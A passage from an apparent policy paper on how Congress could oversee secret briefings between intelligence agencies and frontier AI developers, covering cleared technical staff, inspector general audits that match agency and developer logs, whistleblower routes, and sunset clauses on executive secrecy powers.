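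Two people cannot cover codebreaking, biology and AI research, and a committee may struggle to recruit even two. A standing technical cell of five or six people, hired jointly by the parties and shared by all six committees, could cover more subjects and keep old notices and forecasts in one place. Congress had a similar body for unclassified work, the Office of Technology Assessment, whose governing board had equal numbers from each party. Congress stopped funding it in 1995, so a shared cell could also lose its funding after an election. If the cell made a mistake, all six committees could repeat it, which is a reason to keep the designated staff as well.

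GAO could help sooner, because it already has positions that require clearances. But Intelligence Community Directive 114 generally keeps information under the intelligence committees' jurisdiction out of GAO reviews of core intelligence work. A committee would probably do better to borrow individual GAO experts and direct their work than to ask GAO to review each briefing.

Outside scientists are best for narrow questions. If a developer claimed a new attack on a particular form of encryption, perhaps only a few dozen people could check the mathematics, and a committee would have no reason to employ one of them all year. The Senate's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025) allow disclosure to certain cleared outsiders who support intelligence activities, if the chairman and vice chairman approve. A statute could have the committees choose a reserve of scientists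 and obtain their clearances in advance, because it would be too late to find the right mathematician after the notice arrives.

None of the recent proposals to change staff access would provide this expertise. One House resolution would exempt some serving military personnel from the limit of two cleared aides, but the committees it lists do not include the science committee. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which is still a bill, has no section on clearances for congressional staff. It would let five intelligence agencies each send two employees a year to work at technology organisations. This would give the agencies up to ten people a year with recent industry experience, but would not add any to the committees that oversee them.

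### Questioning the people who did the work

Even good staff cannot learn everything from a document. Malik and colleagues proposed a right to question technical reviewers. That right should cover the developer's own researchers as well as agency evaluators.

The committees' current rules are poorly suited to questioning by technical staff. Under the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *HPSCI Rules 119th Congress*, each member normally has five minutes to question a witness at a hearing, though the committee can authorise staff to ask questions. A deposition, which is sworn questioning outside a hearing, allows rounds of up to an hour, but only members and designated committee lawyers may ask the questions. A specialist can attend but would have to pass notes to a lawyer. The House committee could amend its rule to let specialists ask questions directly.

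Agency officials and agency lawyers may not attend depositions, so an NSA evaluator who thinks a report overstated a result can say so without a supervisor in the room. Both intelligence committees require a witness's lawyer to hold a clearance for classified sessions and to prove it 24 hours beforehand, and a small private developer may have no cleared lawyer to send with its researcher. The statute could let the committee take the company's technical evidence in a separate closed session without classified material. It should also provide that a secrecy agreement with the company or the government does not bar a researcher from answering the committee.

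### What a notice should attach

The evidence belongs with the 30-day assessment, not the short first notice, although the agency should send any existing test report at once. The statute could require the following:

> The assessment shall attach:
>
> 1. the results of each relevant test, including failed attempts;
> 2. the method, including the model version, tools, safeguards, time allowed, number of attempts and scoring rules;
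> 3. the range of plausible results, and the assumptions behind any forecast;
> 4. any written dissent from an evaluator, analyst or researcher who worked on the claim;
> 5. a list of what the agency or developer withheld, stating for each item the reason and whether the conclusion depends on that item.

In the encryption case, the third item would have required the agency to say how much computing power the developers thought they needed, and whether that meant a month in an existing data centre or ten years in one that did not exist.

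The fourth item should include the dissenter's own words, because a summary by the person they disagree with may soften the objection. The statute could keep the file readable by limiting dissents to two pages and to disagreements that would change the main conclusion.

The fifth item is based on METR's terms with Anthropic. With an entry such as "three charts of training efficiency, withheld as trade secrets, on which the estimate of a doubling depends", staff would know what to ask for. "Training details withheld" would be too vague to satisfy the requirement.

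### Trade secrets, borrowed experts and added readers

Most of a developer's training methods are unclassified, so clearance rules alone would not stop competitors from learning them. The Senate intelligence committee's rules partly address this by letting the committee treat unclassified material from closed sessions as "committee sensitive" and refer people who disclose it without permission to the ethics committee. An AI statute should require every committee that receives notices to provide equivalent protection. It could also let staff inspect the most valuable details at the developer's office without taking copies. A member could still reveal a trade secret on the floor. The chamber could punish the member, but the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would prevent the company from suing.

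The best-qualified experts will often have worked for a developer, own its shares or hope to work there. Agency employees on loan have a conflict too, because they may not want to embarrass the agency they will return to. A starting point is the Senate bill's fellowship, which would require fellows to promise not to use what they know about their agency's purchasing to benefit their host, and to return to intelligence work for twice the length of the fellowship. An expert on loan to Congress should disclose all financial ties, sell shares in frontier developers, stay out of matters involving a recent employer and wait a year before joining a company whose secrets they have read. Stricter rules, such as excluding anyone who has ever worked for a developer, would leave committees with people who know the subject mainly from reading about it.

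Each added reader also gives a foreign intelligence service another person to target. In 2025, a database of applicants for jobs with House Democrats exposed the personal details of more than 450 people with Top Secret clearances online, according to Political Wire's *Hundreds With 'Top Secret' Clearance Exposed* (2025), which cited Wired. The article does not say that any classified information leaked, but a list like that is useful to anyone recruiting spies.

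If 400 people already know of a discovery, telling the twelve designated specialists would increase that number by 3 percent. Most of the specialists would not need enough detail to reproduce an attack, and the agency could show that detail only to the one or two people checking it. A House resolution from April 2026 would require everyone with classified access to take counterintelligence training in each Congress, and staff who finished it late could lose access for up to 180 days, according to congress.wiki's *STOP Resolution* (2026). The training is sensible, but a 180-day suspension could leave a committee without its only AI specialist for half a year. Each committee should therefore name a cleared substitute, even though one more person would then see the material.

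## Auditing compliance through inspectors general

Cleared specialists can examine a notice only if an agency sends one, so someone else has to look for briefings that agencies failed to report to Congress. Inside the executive branch, that job usually falls to an inspector general, an official who audits an agency with some independence and reports to both its head and Congress.

### What an inspector general can demand

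50 U.S.C. 3033 places the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community within the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, gives the inspector general access to every employee and contractor of the intelligence agencies, and to all records about programmes under the Director's authority. An agency cannot withhold a record merely because it is in a restricted compartment.

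The inspector general can also subpoena documents and data from private parties, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. A frontier developer might therefore have to hand over its correspondence with the NSA. The inspector general cannot subpoena the NSA itself and has to rely on the right of access. If that fails and no alternative is left, the inspector general must immediately tell the intelligence committees about any significant documents the agency has withheld.

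The inspector general reports ordinary findings to the Director twice a year, and the Director has 30 days to pass each report to the committees. The Director has seven days to pass on a report of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems.

The Director can stop any audit, before or after it begins, by deciding that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. The Director must then send the committees a statement of reasons within seven days, and the inspector general may send comments on it. Under a related law, the Secretary of Defense has a similar power over the NSA's own inspector general, who audits only that agency and also reports to Congress twice a year. Neither inspector general would normally audit CAISI, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which has its own inspector general.

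These arrangements would give the Director, Jay Clayton, too many roles in an AI statute. He would compile the quarterly list of briefings, lead the task force that deals with the companies, supervise the inspector general who checks the list, and decide whether the check could go ahead. The simplest fix is to exempt this audit from the Director's power to stop it. If the executive branch will not accept that, the statute could limit any halt to 30 days.

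### The 2007 review of national security letters

Congress has ordered audits of secret work before. When it renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it told the Justice Department's inspector general to review the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand telephone, internet and financial records without a court order. *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Requests* (Fine, 2007), the inspector general's testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, describes how the review worked.

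Fine's staff interviewed more than 100 people and visited four of the eight FBI field offices that had made the most requests. There they examined 77 investigative files containing 293 letters from 2003 to 2005. Seventeen of the files, or 22 percent, contained at least one possible violation that the FBI had not reported. The staff found 22 such violations, almost as many as the 26 that the entire FBI had identified in three years.

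The staff chose the files by judgement to cover different kinds of cases, so nobody can calculate a valid margin of error. If the sample had been random, the true share would probably be between 14 and 33 percent of files. Fine saw no reason to think the four offices were unusual.

The review's findings on record-keeping are even more relevant to AI briefings. The FBI used a database to prepare its classified reports to Congress. Fine's staff found about 17 percent more letters in the paper files than in the database, so the figures Congress received were significantly too low. The FBI also had no policy of keeping signed copies of the letters, which made a full audit impossible.

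Fine found no deliberate violations in the files and blamed carelessness, confusion and poor supervision. An auditor of AI briefings should probably expect the same, but Congress is just as uninformed when an agency forgets to log a meeting as when it hides one.

The review came out in March 2007, between 14 months and just over four years after the events. The FBI accepted every recommendation, began building a new tracking system and started audits in all 56 field offices. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) then checked these corrections and examined letters from 2006. According to 6abc's *Audit finds more FBI privacy abuses*, the FBI judged that 34 violations from 2006 needed reporting to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, compared with 19 from the previous three years combined. Requests had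 risen by less than 5 percent, so better reporting is a more likely explanation than a surge in misconduct.

### The 2009 review of warrantless surveillance

In July 2008 Congress used the FISA Amendments Act to order a joint review of the surveillance programme that Senator Rockefeller had been unable to evaluate. The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence interviewed about 200 people, read thousands of documents and finished exactly a year later. They gave Congress a classified report and published a shorter one, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009).

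The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. The Justice Department's inspector general was more critical, concluding that the White House had told too few of the department's lawyers about the programme for them to review its legality properly. For more than a year, John Yoo was the only lawyer doing that review in the office that advises the executive branch on the law. His successors found serious flaws in his work, and several senior officials nearly resigned in March 2004 over the resulting dispute with the White House. Oversight staff in the office of the Director of National Intelligence also got access to the programme late.

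The review gives a rare count of briefings to Congress. The NSA's directors gave about 49 between October 2001 and January 2007, only 17 of them before newspapers exposed the programme in December 2005. That is roughly one every three months before then and more than two a month afterwards.

The Justice Department's inspector general could not establish exactly what Yoo had discussed with the White House, because five former officials, including Yoo and Attorney General John Ashcroft, declined to be interviewed or did not reply. An audit of AI briefings would have the same difficulty with former officials and company researchers, because section 3033 allows subpoenas for documents and data but not for testimony. In 2009, Congress gave the Defense Department's inspector general the power to compel testimony from people outside the federal government, and an AI statute could grant the same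 power.

The review appeared two and a half years after the programme ended, when the law had already changed. Its main practical recommendation was that the Justice Department check whether it had withheld evidence from defendants in terrorism cases. The review was valuable as a historical record, but it came nearly eight years after the surveillance began.

### Matching two logs

The FBI review worked because the auditors had a second set of records to compare with the first. An AI statute can create one deliberately:

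> Each frontier developer, and each agency that communicates with one, shall keep a log of all communications between them about unreleased models, non-public research or requests covered by this Act. Each entry shall state the date, participants, subject, means of communication and any notice given to Congress. Each party shall send its log to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community within 15 days of the end of each quarter and keep it for five years.

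The entries should be short, because intelligence agencies do not reliably keep good records. They have had to produce audited financial statements since 2014, but only one has achieved a clean audit, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Where an agency is a developer's customer and its engineers talk with the developer's every day, one line per project per day would be enough.

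The inspector general would compare the two logs and investigate every contact that appears in only one. If the developer lists a call that the NSA does not, an auditor can ask the officials on the call why they left it out. If both logs include the call but Congress received no notice, the auditor can ask who decided it was not significant.

The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many contacts neither side logged. Suppose the agency logs 160 contacts, the developer logs 150, and 120 appear in both. The agency has recorded 80 percent of the developer's contacts. If its 160 entries are also 80 percent of all contacts, the true total is about 200. The two logs together list 190, which leaves about ten contacts in neither. This assumes that each side omits contacts independently of the other. If they have agreed to keep a meeting out of both logs, the estimate will be too low.

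### How many contacts to sample

To find contacts that neither side logged, the auditor should draw a random sample of contacts from visitor records, official calendars, call records and email headers. The auditor should then check whether each one appears in the logs and in the quarterly list sent to Congress.

If a share *p* of contacts went unreported, a random sample of *n* contacts will include at least one unreported contact with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5 percent unreported and a sample of 60, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent.

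| Share unreported | Sample of 15 | Sample of 60 | Sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 54% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The 95 percent figure applies only if the agency had to report every contact in the sample. That is true for the quarterly list, which must include all covered contacts, so a sample of 60 is enough to test it. Separate notices are harder to test because only significant briefings require them. If one contact in ten is significant and the agency fails to send notice of 5 percent of those, a sample of 60 has only a 26 percent chance of including a briefing that lacks the required notice. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take a sample of about 600 contacts.

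Random sampling works well for detecting repeated failures to report but is likely to miss a single hidden meeting. If an agency had 2,000 contacts in a year and concealed one briefing on encryption, a sample of 60 would have a 3 percent chance of including it. The inspector general should therefore examine every contact that involved a senior official or a request to a developer, and sample only the rest.

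None of this catches a conversation on a private phone that leaves no official trace. An AI statute should at least require officials to log any conversation with a developer on a private phone or messaging app, so that an official who leaves one out has broken a clear rule.

### Why the check should run every quarter

An annual audit can show whether an agency was honest, and officials who expect one will probably keep better records, but it cannot warn Congress in time. If an agency failed to report a briefing held on 1 January and the inspector general published that year's audit three months after the year ended, Congress would learn of the omission 15 months after the briefing. By then, at METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizon would be about 18 times as long.

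The existing twice-yearly reports are faster but still slow. An omission on 1 April could reach the committees as late as 30 November.

A rolling check would compare the logs each quarter and give the committees the results within 45 days of the quarter's end. The oldest omission would be about four and a half months old when the committees received the results, and the time horizon would have grown about 2.4 times in that period. If the NSA had left the encryption talks of July 2026 out of its log while the developers recorded them, the committees could have known by 14 November, after Anthropic reportedly paused its work but before the public warning.

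Sampling 60 contacts every quarter would be better than splitting a yearly sample of 60 into four samples of 15. The table shows that a sample of 15 has only a 54 percent chance of catching an omission when 5 percent of contacts are missing from the log. The inspector general would have to check 240 contacts a year, but checking whether a meeting appears in a log takes much less work than reading FBI case files, some of which filled 20 or 30 boxes.

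### Removal, vacancies and missing expertise

Under section 3033, the President must give the intelligence committees 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing the inspector general. Most other inspectors general have similar protection. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them without giving this notice. Eight sued, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, who had previously held the same post at the NSA. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate anyone, partly because the President could give proper notice and remove them again.

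The notice rule therefore gives Congress a month's warning at best. To ensure that a successor can finish an audit, the statute could assign the duty to the office and require it to keep all working papers. This is safer than forbidding removal during an audit, which would invite a constitutional challenge. Section 3033 already provides that if the inspector general leaves, the deputy normally takes over. The President can substitute only someone with recent experience in an inspector general's office, and only after 30 days' notice to the committees.

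Vacancies are a less obvious problem. An acting inspector general signed the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2024 to 31 March 2025* (2025), and the message in the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026) came from the deputy, so the agency seems to have gone at least a year without a confirmed inspector general. An acting official can still audit, but may be less willing to challenge the agency's leaders. The statute could let the committees' designated specialists inspect both logs themselves if the quarterly results are more than 30 days late for any reason.

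An inspector general can compare dates and names without knowing about AI, but would need that knowledge to decide whether an agency should have recognised a result as significant. Section 3033 lets the inspector general hire individual experts at no more than a senior civil servant's daily rate, which is unlikely to attract many people from frontier developers. It also allows contracts with outside organisations, subject to available funds. It would be cheaper for the inspector general to identify the contacts that produced no notice and for the committees' specialists to judge whether they should have.

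### Whistleblowers

If an agency and a developer agree to log nothing, an employee may be the only source of information about a briefing. Staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Once the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If it is, the Director of National Intelligence has seven more days to forward it to the committees. The 21-day process is faster than any audit. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee can go to the committees directly after notifying the Director and following security instructions. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) provides a parallel route for NSA staff and contractors.

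This route failed in 2019. On 12 August an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August. The Justice Department then advised that the complaint was not an "urgent concern", because it did not involve an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, about three weeks after the deadline, and only because Atkinson had told them about it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

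Congress responded in 2022 by giving the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*. The notes show that it also widened the definition beyond activities under the Director's authority. But a complaint must still relate to an "intelligence activity", the same undefined term that makes the duty to report AI briefings uncertain. No court can review what the Director or the inspector general does with a complaint. An AI statute should therefore provide that failing to give a required notice is always an urgent concern.

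Company employees have weaker protection. If their employer has a contract with an intelligence agency, they can probably use the same route. Otherwise they can still go to the inspector general, who may accept complaints from "any person". But section 3033 provides confidentiality and protection from reprisals only to employees of the intelligence community. A 2024 amendment bars penalties under secrecy agreements against people without clearances who disclose classified information to the inspector general. Most of a developer's research is unclassified, so an engineer who reported an unlogged briefing might have less protection than one who disclosed classified information.

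A 2025 California law protects some AI developers' employees when they report catastrophic risks to federal authorities, but it may not cover reports of a missing log entry. The federal statute should let employees of any AI developer report a missed notice to the inspector general or the intelligence committees, forbid retaliation against them, and override any secrecy agreement that would prevent such a report.

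### What the House bill would change

The House intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would strengthen the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community in a different way, by giving the office what the House Intelligence Committee's summary (2026) calls "critical law enforcement authorities". The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, had proposed the same idea in June in a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026). That bill would extend to the office a law that lets other inspectors general and their agents carry firearms, make arrests and carry out search warrants.

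Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, supports the change. In a statement quoted by Federal News Network, he argued that these powers could have exposed past intelligence abuses sooner and "would have changed the incentives". That is plausible for deliberate concealment, since an official who considered destroying a log, as Poindexter destroyed a finding, would have more to fear from an auditor with a search warrant. The powers would have made little difference to the FBI's missing letters, which resulted mostly from carelessness.

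Crawford's separate bill leaves the Director's power to stop an audit unchanged, so the Director could still order an inspector general, even one with armed agents, not to compare the logs.

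## Deciding what should expire, and when

The draft statute would let the President limit a notice to the Gang of Eight for 30 days, and might let the Director of National Intelligence halt an audit for the same period. Such powers tend to outlast the need for them, because few people outside the executive branch can tell when secrecy is no longer necessary. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a power or duty on a set date unless Congress renews it.

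### Who has to win the vote

A sunset clause means that a provision's supporters must pass a new law to keep it, instead of its opponents having to pass one to remove it. Passing a law requires both chambers, usually 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and the President's signature, so the side that wins if nothing passes has a large advantage.

If the duty to notify expired after two years, a President who disliked it could veto the renewal, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to keep a duty it had already enacted. If only the power to restrict notice expired, the President would have to ask Congress to renew it, and 41 senators could block the renewal.

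| What expires | If Congress does nothing | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | Only the general reporting rules apply | Officials who would rather not report |
| Power to limit or delay notice | The full committees get every notice on time | The committees |
| Technical definitions, with no fallback | Nobody can say when a developer has crossed a threshold | Developers and officials who would rather not report |
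| Technical definitions, with a broad fallback | Developers and agencies must report more | The committees |

An expired duty to notify is also easy to overlook. Agencies complain when they lose a surveillance power, but when a duty to notify lapses, the committees receive fewer notices and cannot tell whether the agencies received fewer briefings. Congress has made this mistake with less secret subjects. In 1995 it set an expiry date for many recurring reports in order to reduce paperwork, and it later had to restore some it still wanted, including the Federal Reserve's report on monetary policy.

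The reporting duties in sections 3091, 3092 and 3093 have no expiry date, so a permanent duty to report AI briefings would not be unusual.

### Section 215 and what members knew

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court order. Congress set it to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed it in March 2006 after short extensions. The renewal law also ordered Fine's review of national security letters, although the FBI's power to issue those letters had no expiry date.

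By the 2011 renewal, the NSA was using section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The executive branch had prepared a classified paper on the programme for members to read before they voted, but the House intelligence committee did not make it available to the rest of the House. Congress extended the section for four years without changing it. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. At the next deadline, in June 2015, Congress let the section lapse for less than two days and then passed a version that ended bulk collection.

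The deadline was just as firm in 2011 as in 2015, but in 2011 many members did not know what they were renewing. This is probably the best argument for keeping the duty to notify permanent, since members would need the notices to judge whether the expiring powers should be renewed.

Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020. The House had passed a renewal with some reforms, but the Senate passed only a short extension, which the House did not take up. In May the Senate approved a version that gave independent advisers a larger role in the surveillance court. President Trump threatened a veto, the House dropped the bill, and Congress has not restored the section since. The FBI could still use the section for investigations begun before the lapse.

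### Section 702 and its deadline in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies, without a court order for each target. Some of those messages are to or from Americans, and members of Congress disagree about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Congress enacted the section in 2008 and has attached an expiry date to every renewal.

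The deadline at the end of 2023 led to the most reform. The month before, Republicans on the House intelligence committee published a long review of the programme, *FISA Reauthorization* (2023). After a short extension, Congress renewed the section for two years in April 2024. According to a fact sheet from Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, that law contains more than 50 reforms.

The 2024 law renewing FISA Section 702 made the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data a legal requirement. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026), the FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The Director of National Intelligence's office called the 2025 increase slight, though it was 34 percent. The FBI had the approval rules before Congress acted, so the renewal deadline may have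 done more to make an improvement permanent than to cause it. Goitein (2026), in testimony critical of the programme, adds that the FBI did not track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher. The 2024 law also let the government compel a far wider range of companies to help with surveillance, so the same deadline led to both new safeguards and broader surveillance powers.

The deadline in April 2026 produced much less. Congress first passed a 10-day extension. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal that increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements for searches related to Americans' information, as ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reported. The House bill also included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate set the bill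 aside in favor of a 45-day extension. "We'll kick the can down the road again," the majority leader, John Thune, said in Fox News' *Senate rejects House's FISA bill, pitches 45-day extension*.

In June, talks broke down over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The House failed to pass another short extension, and section 702 expired on 12 June. It was the first lapse since 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms.

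Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders and directives already in force remain valid until their own expiry dates. The surveillance court approved a year of collection in March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after Section 702 expired.

*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Himes and Senator Warner want to renew Section 702 before the new Congress arrives in January, while Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. *Don’t put Section 702 spying law renewal in defense bill* (Starks, 2026) reports that advocacy groups oppose including it.

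The 2026 deadline also failed to produce the disclosure senators most wanted. In April Tom Cotton and Warner, who lead the Senate intelligence committee, asked the administration to publish the court's March opinion within 15 days. In their letter, quoted in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), they wrote that the opinion should inform the Senate's debate on renewal. It was still unpublished in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. An AI statute could give such a request more force by ending the executive's secrecy powers early if the executive does not deliver the evidence Congress needs for a review.

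### The cybersecurity act's four deadlines

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, has had four expiry dates in less than fifteen months. Congress originally gave it ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown, returned on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The next extension was retroactive to the first lapse and ran to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

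Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the February extension left the act's substance unchanged. The act still does not specifically address AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

Several bills would extend the act to 2035, and one passed a House committee unanimously, but they are stuck because the deadline gave one senator leverage on a different subject. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee, will not support a long extension unless it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

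The practical damage seems modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share. A developer deciding whether to show Congress a trade secret might be more cautious, because it could not take the secret back if the legal protection expired. Protection for developers who give notice should therefore be permanent, and the AI statute should contain it in full. If the statute only referred to the 2015 act, the protection could disappear whenever that act lapsed.

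### Whether deadlines lead to real reviews

Other laws suggest that a date alone achieves little. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires each chamber of Congress to consider, every six months, whether to end a national emergency. Congress ignored this requirement for more than four decades, because ignoring it had no consequences. Each emergency also expires after a year unless the President renews it, which doesn't require a vote. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. The 180-day restriction in the covert-action rules has the same weakness, because the President can keep renewing it.

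From 2005, British ministers could use "control orders" to restrict terrorism suspects without a criminal trial, but the power expired each year unless Parliament voted to renew it. Parliament renewed it every time until it replaced the system in 2011. Members could accept or reject each renewal but not amend it, so anyone who wanted a milder version had to choose between the existing power and none.

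Texas sets expiry dates for most state agencies, usually twelve years apart. A permanent commission with its own staff reviews each agency and recommends changes before the legislature votes. The state has abolished dozens of agencies this way. Twelve years is far too long for AI, but having staff prepare the review would help at any interval. The cleared specialists on the committees could prepare the review of an AI statute, using the quarterly lists and the inspector general's log checks.

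### One, two or five years

At METR's estimated doubling time, the best models' time horizon grows tenfold in one year, about a hundredfold in two, and about a thousandfold in three, the length of a pilot in the pending Senate intelligence bill. Five years would give a factor of about 100,000, but that extrapolates too far to be a useful forecast. The past five years are a better guide. Under a five-year expiry date, Congress would only now be reviewing a law passed in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about two years before the government founded the office that became CAISI.

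One year is about right for technical definitions, as long as Congress does not have to vote on them. The official who maintains the tests could replace them each year. To discourage automatic renewal, the statute could require the official to report how current models perform on each test, since a test that every new model passes no longer distinguishes between them.

One year is too short for the secrecy powers. Congress would have at most four quarterly lists to study before it voted, and would probably resort to stopgap extensions. Two years would give it about eight lists and guarantee a vote in every Congress.

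An expiry date at the end of September could coincide with a government shutdown, and one in December of an election year would leave the decision to departing members. An expiry date of 30 June in an odd-numbered year would give a new Congress six months to prepare, in which time a specialist hired in January could get a clearance.

### Reviews that do not wait for the date

The statute could start a review sooner by requiring the committees to hold a closed hearing within 60 days of a notice that a developer had crossed a threshold, or after the President had restricted three notices in a year. Both events would already be in the committees' records, so nobody could delay the review by arguing about whether it was due. The duty to hold the hearing should pass to the new committees when Congress changes, because if Anthropic's announcement on 10 November 2026 had started such a review, the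 hearing would have been due by 9 January 2027, six days after the new Congress opens.

The safer options are to end the President's powers on a fixed date or when the executive misses a reporting deadline. Congress should not make them end merely because a committee has voted against them or failed to hold a hearing. After *Chadha*, a court might treat that as an unlawful veto by a committee.

Expedited votes would help with blockades like Paul's. A renewal bill could go to the floor automatically after 30 days in committee, with limited debate and only amendments about notice to Congress. A limit like that on amendments would have kept the digital currency ban out of a surveillance bill while still allowing a vote on warrants. But if limited debate removed the need for 60 votes in the Senate, a simple majority could restore the President's secrecy powers. Either chamber can also change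 its procedures later, so an expedited vote is not guaranteed.

### Cliff edges and bargaining

The histories of section 702 and the 2015 act support the objection that repeated deadlines lead to brinkmanship. Members wait until the last week, pass short extensions, and demand concessions on unrelated subjects. If the duty to notify expired, the executive could demand weaker triggers in return for renewing it, and Congress would have to bargain to be told about the briefings.

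If only the secrecy powers expire, Congress gets most of the leverage, and a missed deadline does less harm. Restrictions already in force can run out normally, as the surveillance orders did, but these would last at most 30 more days. After that, the committees would receive every notice in full and on time. The power to withhold details that would let someone reproduce an attack should be permanent, to limit the damage from a leak. Otherwise, a missed vote could give dozens of people access to working attack methods.

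An expiry date may not settle the matter, because the executive can look for another way to do the same thing. In June Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by section 702, according to the Congressional Research Service. A President could similarly claim a constitutional right to restrict notices after the statutory power had ended. The wording should at least state which rule then applies:

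> (a) The duties to give notice, submit quarterly lists and keep logs under this Act, and the legal protections for those who give notice, do not expire. No general law that ends recurring reports to Congress applies to them.
>
> (b) The powers to limit a notice to the Gang of Eight, to delay notice of a request in an emergency, and to halt an audit expire on 30 June 2029. Only an Act of Congress may renew them.
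>
> (c) If, by 31 January 2029, the Director of National Intelligence has not given the congressional intelligence committees a report on every use of the powers in (b), those powers expire on 1 March 2029.
>
> (d) A restriction or delay in force when the power used to impose it expires ends on the date already set for it or 30 days after it began, whichever is earlier. Every later notice shall go to all the recipients named in this Act, within the ordinary deadlines.
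>
> (e) Each technical test expires 12 months after it takes effect. Until a new test is in force, developers and agencies shall give notice of any result on a subject listed in this Act that is a substantial advance on publicly available models.

The dates assume that Congress passes the statute in the first half of 2027. After the emergency power in (b) expires, an official would have to tell the committees before asking a developer to stop work. The statute should allow the official to tell them by telephone, so that an urgent request is delayed only by minutes. The fallback in (e) is deliberately broad, to give developers and agencies a reason to press the responsible official to issue a more precise test on time.

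## Designing a delayed public report

When Congress votes in 2029 on renewing the secrecy powers, its committees will have the notices, lists and audit results. Those documents are secret, so voters will have no way to judge the decision. A delayed public report, an unclassified account that the government publishes after a set interval, would give them some information to judge it by. A drafter has to decide what the report contains, how long the government may wait to publish it, who may remove material, and what happens if the government misses the deadline.

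Five existing laws answer these questions in different ways.

| Subject | What the public gets | Deadline | Who controls the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance statistics (50 U.S.C. 1873) | Counts, some shown only as "fewer than 500" | Every April, for the previous year | Director of National Intelligence |
| Secret orders to companies (50 U.S.C. 1874) | Counts in bands, if the company chooses to publish | None, but a minimum wait for most figures | The statute sets the bands |
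| Surveillance-court opinions (50 U.S.C. 1872) | Full text, redacted text or a summary | 180 days after a review begins | Director, consulting the Attorney General |
| Software flaws (50 U.S.C. 3316a) | Two counts | Yearly | Director |
| Diplomatic history (22 U.S.C. 4351–4353) | Documents with marked deletions | 30 years after the events | The agency that wrote each document |

### How well the deadlines have held

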